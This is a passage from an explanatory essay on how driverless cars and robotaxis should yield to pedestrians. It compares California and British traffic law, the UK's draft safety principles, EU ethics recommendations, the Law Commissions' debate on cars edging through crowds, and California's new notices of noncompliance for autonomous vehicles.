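Some disabled passengers can't walk far or drive, so a car that takes them to the door may be their only way to get around alone. In Millard-Ball's imagined city, where cars drop people at the edge of busy districts, these passengers would lose access that others could easily do without. Deliveries matter too, since a van carrying groceries or medicine may be saving several people a trip. If pedestrians often hold it up, the delays are likely to affect its customers, some of whom can't leave home.

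These claims are stronger for some vehicles than for others. A robotaxi carrying one healthy adult has a much weaker claim than a bus, and Himmelreich worries that automated cars could undermine public transport. A city could give buses their own lanes, let cars with disabled passengers into streets closed to other cars, and set delivery hours, while making it easier to cross everywhere else. Leaving it to whoever dares to step out would be a bad way to share the street, because the young and bold would gain most. A lower speed limit or an extra crossing would also help an elderly person who would never risk stepping out.

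## What traffic law and official guidance require

Traffic law partly settles who should wait. Drivers must give way to a pedestrian on a marked crossing in both California, where robotaxis carry passengers every day, and Great Britain, which is still writing its rules for them. Both places have looser rules about pedestrians who are still at the kerb, and neither sets a specific speed for passing them.

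### Who has priority at a crossing

California law usually treats the strip of road joining the pavements at a junction as a crosswalk, even if it is unmarked. Under the rule reproduced in Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 21950*, drivers must yield to pedestrians crossing in marked or unmarked crosswalks, and must slow down when necessary for their safety. Pedestrians may not suddenly step into the path of a vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard, or needlessly hold up traffic while in the crosswalk. Drivers still owe due care to a pedestrian who breaks these rules.

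Away from crosswalks, pedestrians must yield to vehicles near enough to be an immediate hazard, though drivers must still take due care, according to Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 21954*. Another section bans crossing outside a crosswalk between neighbouring junctions that both have signals. Since January 2023, however, police may not stop a pedestrian under these rules unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. Officers in San Diego must be able to explain what that danger was, according to the City of San Diego's *Freedom to Walk Act Updates to Vehicle Code*.

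Britain's Highway Code mixes legal duties, marked "must", with advice, marked "should". Ignoring the advice is not an offence in itself, but a court can take it into account. Drivers must give way to a pedestrian who has stepped onto a zebra crossing, and since January 2022 the Code has also advised them to give way to people waiting there. At a junction, it advises a turning driver to give way to people crossing, or waiting to cross, a road the driver is turning into or out of. Pedestrians can generally cross other roads where they like. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission noted in 2018 that the UK has never had a jaywalking law.

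| Where the pedestrian is | California | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| On a marked crossing without signals | Driver must yield | Driver must give way |
| Waiting beside it | No express duty to yield | Driver should give way |
| Crossing at an unmarked junction | Driver must yield | Driver should give way when turning |
| Crossing elsewhere | Pedestrian must yield to a vehicle that is an immediate hazard | No general priority rule |

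In every row, the driver must also take due care.

Whether a pedestrian is waiting or crossing can determine whether a robotaxi must yield. Geoffrey Fowler had stepped onto the marked crosswalk when Waymo's cars drove past him, so they probably broke California's rule, although a lawyer could argue that a man standing still is not crossing. If he had stayed on the kerb, the rule would not have required them to yield.

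The law also sets some limits on yielding. California bans drivers from stopping in a way that blocks normal traffic unless safety or the law requires the stop. In Britain it is an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for other people if this inconveniences them, and prosecutors' guidance gives braking without good cause as an example. British law therefore requires courtesy as well as caution, and protects the drivers behind as well as the pedestrian. A car has a good safety reason to stop for someone who might step out, but not for a man reading a newspaper ten metres from the road, though a prosecution over one short stop seems unlikely.

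Both places also forbid drivers from overtaking a vehicle that has stopped at a crossing for a pedestrian. This rule addresses the danger from drivers approaching in the next lane, but it applies only at crossings. A car that stops mid-block to let a pedestrian cross encourages them to step into the path of drivers who may lawfully overtake it.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely" and "legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. A vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. To define safety, ministers must publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

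The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) keeps to this minimum, setting the standard as equivalent to careful and competent drivers, although ministers could have aimed higher. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, that a planned United Nations regulation uses the same standard as the draft, and that extra demands could delay cars that would make roads safer. The consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026, and ministers plan to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

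Of the three human baselines (average, lawful and best), the draft's standard is closest to the lawful driver. The Department for Transport notes that the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers has to use British drivers who are unimpaired and attentive and who obey traffic rules. A developer therefore could not defend a car that yielded at 40 percent of crossings by showing that local drivers did the same. The draft also takes in part of the best-driver baseline, because under it, cars should predict hazards and act before they develop. Slowing beside a parked van in case a child is behind it would fit that principle.

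In an earlier government consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39 percent opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. In the latest consultation, one respondent warned that a higher standard might make human drivers more aggressive if automated cars seemed too cautious. The department cites no evidence for this version of the argument about obstructive cars.

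The draft asks cars to be considerate around pedestrians, particularly children and older or disabled people, but doesn't say how long a car should wait for them. The most important words may be in the first principle, under which cars should follow traffic laws "and the Highway Code". If regulators take this to include the Code's advice, a car that habitually drove past people waiting at zebra crossings could fail to get authorisation, even though a human driver who did the same would not automatically commit an offence. The explanation beneath the principle mentions laws, speed limits, signs and road markings but not the advice, so the final version needs to make clear whether the principle covers it.

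The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because early fleets will drive too few miles to show whether they have met it. The draft instead relies on behaviour that examiners can test. This suits yielding, since an examiner could watch a car meet several hundred pedestrians long before there were enough injuries to count. But the draft sets no pass mark for such a test.

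### The European recommendations

In 2020 an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which makes 20 non-binding recommendations. The group wanted automated cars to put no category of road user at greater risk than conventional driving does. It also recommended reducing existing inequalities, which might mean that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. The group thought cars should adapt to vulnerable road users so that those users don't have to adapt to new dangers.

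This is more demanding than the British draft. Suppose automated cars cut injuries to people in vehicles by 80 percent and injuries to pedestrians by 10 percent. That result arguably meets the British draft's two conditions, which are better safety for all and no disproportionate increase in anyone's risk. The European group would still have reason to object, because pedestrians would bear a larger share of the remaining injuries.

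Like the duty of care, the recommendations about risk support slowing down near pedestrians more clearly than stopping for all of them.

### Whether a car may edge through a crowd

A human driver leaving a car park through a crowd often creeps forward until people move. In 2018 the two Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, asked whether an automated car should ever be programmed to do this, with some chance of injuring a pedestrian who didn't move. They also asked how to limit the practice to appropriate circumstances if it was acceptable.

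The Commissions had practical reasons for asking whether automated cars should edge through pedestrians. The Scottish Law Commission paper cites a trial in which pedestrians knowingly obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours. It also cites Fox and colleagues' game-theory argument that a car needs a credible threat to make progress. The Commissions thought edging might be acceptable on a busy shopping street. It would clearly be wrong if the crowd had gathered round an injured person, and software might not distinguish the two situations.

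Of the 125 people and organisations that answered, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Many respondents found the idea shocking, according to the Scottish Law Commission's 2019 analysis of the answers. Opponents worried most about people who are deaf or blind or who can't move aside quickly. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans objected that edging would entrench the dominance of cars.

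Charles Fox, one of the researchers behind Sequential Chicken, supported edging most strongly, repeating his argument for a credible threat. The driving-software company Wayve thought edging would probably be necessary in most city centres. The Freight Transport Association would have allowed it where pedestrians were moving, but not where they were standing still.

The engineering consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety pointed out that the question combined two separate acts, moving forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting the car touch them. With the braking figures used earlier (4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds), a car moving at half a metre a second can stop in 18 centimetres, so it could creep towards a crowd and still stop well short of anyone who stayed put. The charity DeafblindUK said that edging would be acceptable only if the sensors stopped the car before any contact.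 Because the question combined the two acts, the 60 objections don't show how many people would reject a car that crept but always stopped before contact. Such a car would get through a crowd that hadn't noticed it or was willing to move, but not past people determined to stay.

Several respondents, including the Automobile Association and the Crown Prosecution Service, wanted the car to hand control to a human in this situation. A robotaxi would have to hand control to someone in a remote control room, who would be poorly placed to push through a crowd. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's summary of their final recommendations, warns that remote staff may misjudge distances on flat screens and feel less urgency and empathy.

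In 2019 the Commissions suggested a forum in which developers and regulators could discuss how road rules apply to automated cars, rather than ruling on edging themselves. In 2022 they formally recommended such a forum, which would include road user groups but have no power to change the rules. In 2018 they thought restricting pedestrians to accommodate automated cars was unjustified "at this time", but left room to reconsider. By 2022 they were firmer, proposing that no existing road user should lose any freedom to use the road for the sake of the cars.

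A shared rule would matter commercially as well as morally, because without one companies could compete by selling passengers a more assertive ride. Fox told the Commissions that a car maker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown some interest in programming its cars to behave that way towards other road users.

### Citing a car with no driver

California police used to have no proper way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. New state rules are a way to close that gap, an official says in a Los Angeles Times report carried by the Miami Herald. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible for the technology.

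*Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gives a company 72 hours to pass on a notice of noncompliance that an officer leaves in its car or sends to it. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer thought the car's driving put people in danger and marked the notice for priority review. The memo attaches no fine to the notice, but the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to report in time.

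The DMV told reporters that it would investigate each notice a company reports and decide what the company had to fix, and that a company unable to fix it could also lose its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). A robotaxi company could easily pay a driver's ordinary fine, so the threat of losing its permit is a much stronger incentive.

The Law Commissions recommended a similar approach for Britain. If an automated car stopped in a box junction, a regulator would find out why before choosing a sanction, from a warning to withdrawal of the vehicle's authorisation. It would not automatically send the company the £130 fine that a human driver gets. This suits software because one faulty rule can cause the same offence at thousands of crossings, and fining the company for each offence would not correct the rule.

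California's notices still depend on an officer seeing the violation. Driverless cars at Fowler's crosswalk might have drawn a dozen notices in a week, but only if an officer had been standing there. The notices also can't deal with lawful discourtesy, such as a car that never lets anyone cross where the car has priority.

### Three cases

The table shows how these rules apply to three encounters. In each, the law settles the clearest part, and the manufacturer's remaining choices affect how cautious or courteous the car is.

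| | What the law requires | What it permits | What it leaves to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone waits at a marked crossing without signals | Approach with care and yield if she starts to cross | Stopping for her, or going first while she waits, though Britain's Code advises against that | How to judge whether she wants to cross, and how long to wait |
| Someone steps out mid-block | Take due care to avoid her, even if she should have waited | Going first at a careful speed while she is still on the kerb | How fast to pass, and what to assume about her next move |
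| A group deliberately blocks the car | Take due care not to injure anyone | Staying put, backing away if it is safe, and calling the police | Whether to creep forward, how close to come, and when to call for help |

At the marked crossing, a car that waits for signs of movement before yielding would comply with California's rule if it could still stop when the woman stepped out. The same software would suit Britain poorly, because the Highway Code advises drivers to yield even to people who are only waiting to cross. A company moving its cars from San Francisco to London would therefore have to make them yield more readily.

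The mid-block case depends on what counts as an "immediate hazard", which California's rules do not define in metres or seconds. In an earlier example, an automated car at 50 km/h could stop in 16 metres, while a human driver needed 33. If a pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead, the human-driven car would be an immediate hazard, but the automated car perhaps would not. If courts accepted that reasoning, better brakes and quicker software would reduce the pedestrian's duty to yield, and Millard-Ball's confident pedestrian would break fewer rules than she appears to.

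If an automated car hits a pedestrian who steps into the road, a court would ask whether the car drove with due care, not whether it followed the formulas in RSS, Mobileye's safety model. The court might decide that a careful driver would have slowed down before she stepped out. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explain that in Britain a self-driving car's insurer pays the victim without proof that anyone was at fault, though her own carelessness could reduce the amount.

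California law bars pedestrians from needlessly delaying traffic in a crosswalk, but police can't stop them for it unless there is an immediate danger of a collision. A robotaxi that has stopped and will reliably stay stopped poses no such danger, which weakens the police's grounds for using the rule against people who block it. Officers can still use other laws, such as the one against false imprisonment if the people blocking the car trap a passenger. In England and Wales, wilfully obstructing a highway is an offence whether or not anyone is in danger.
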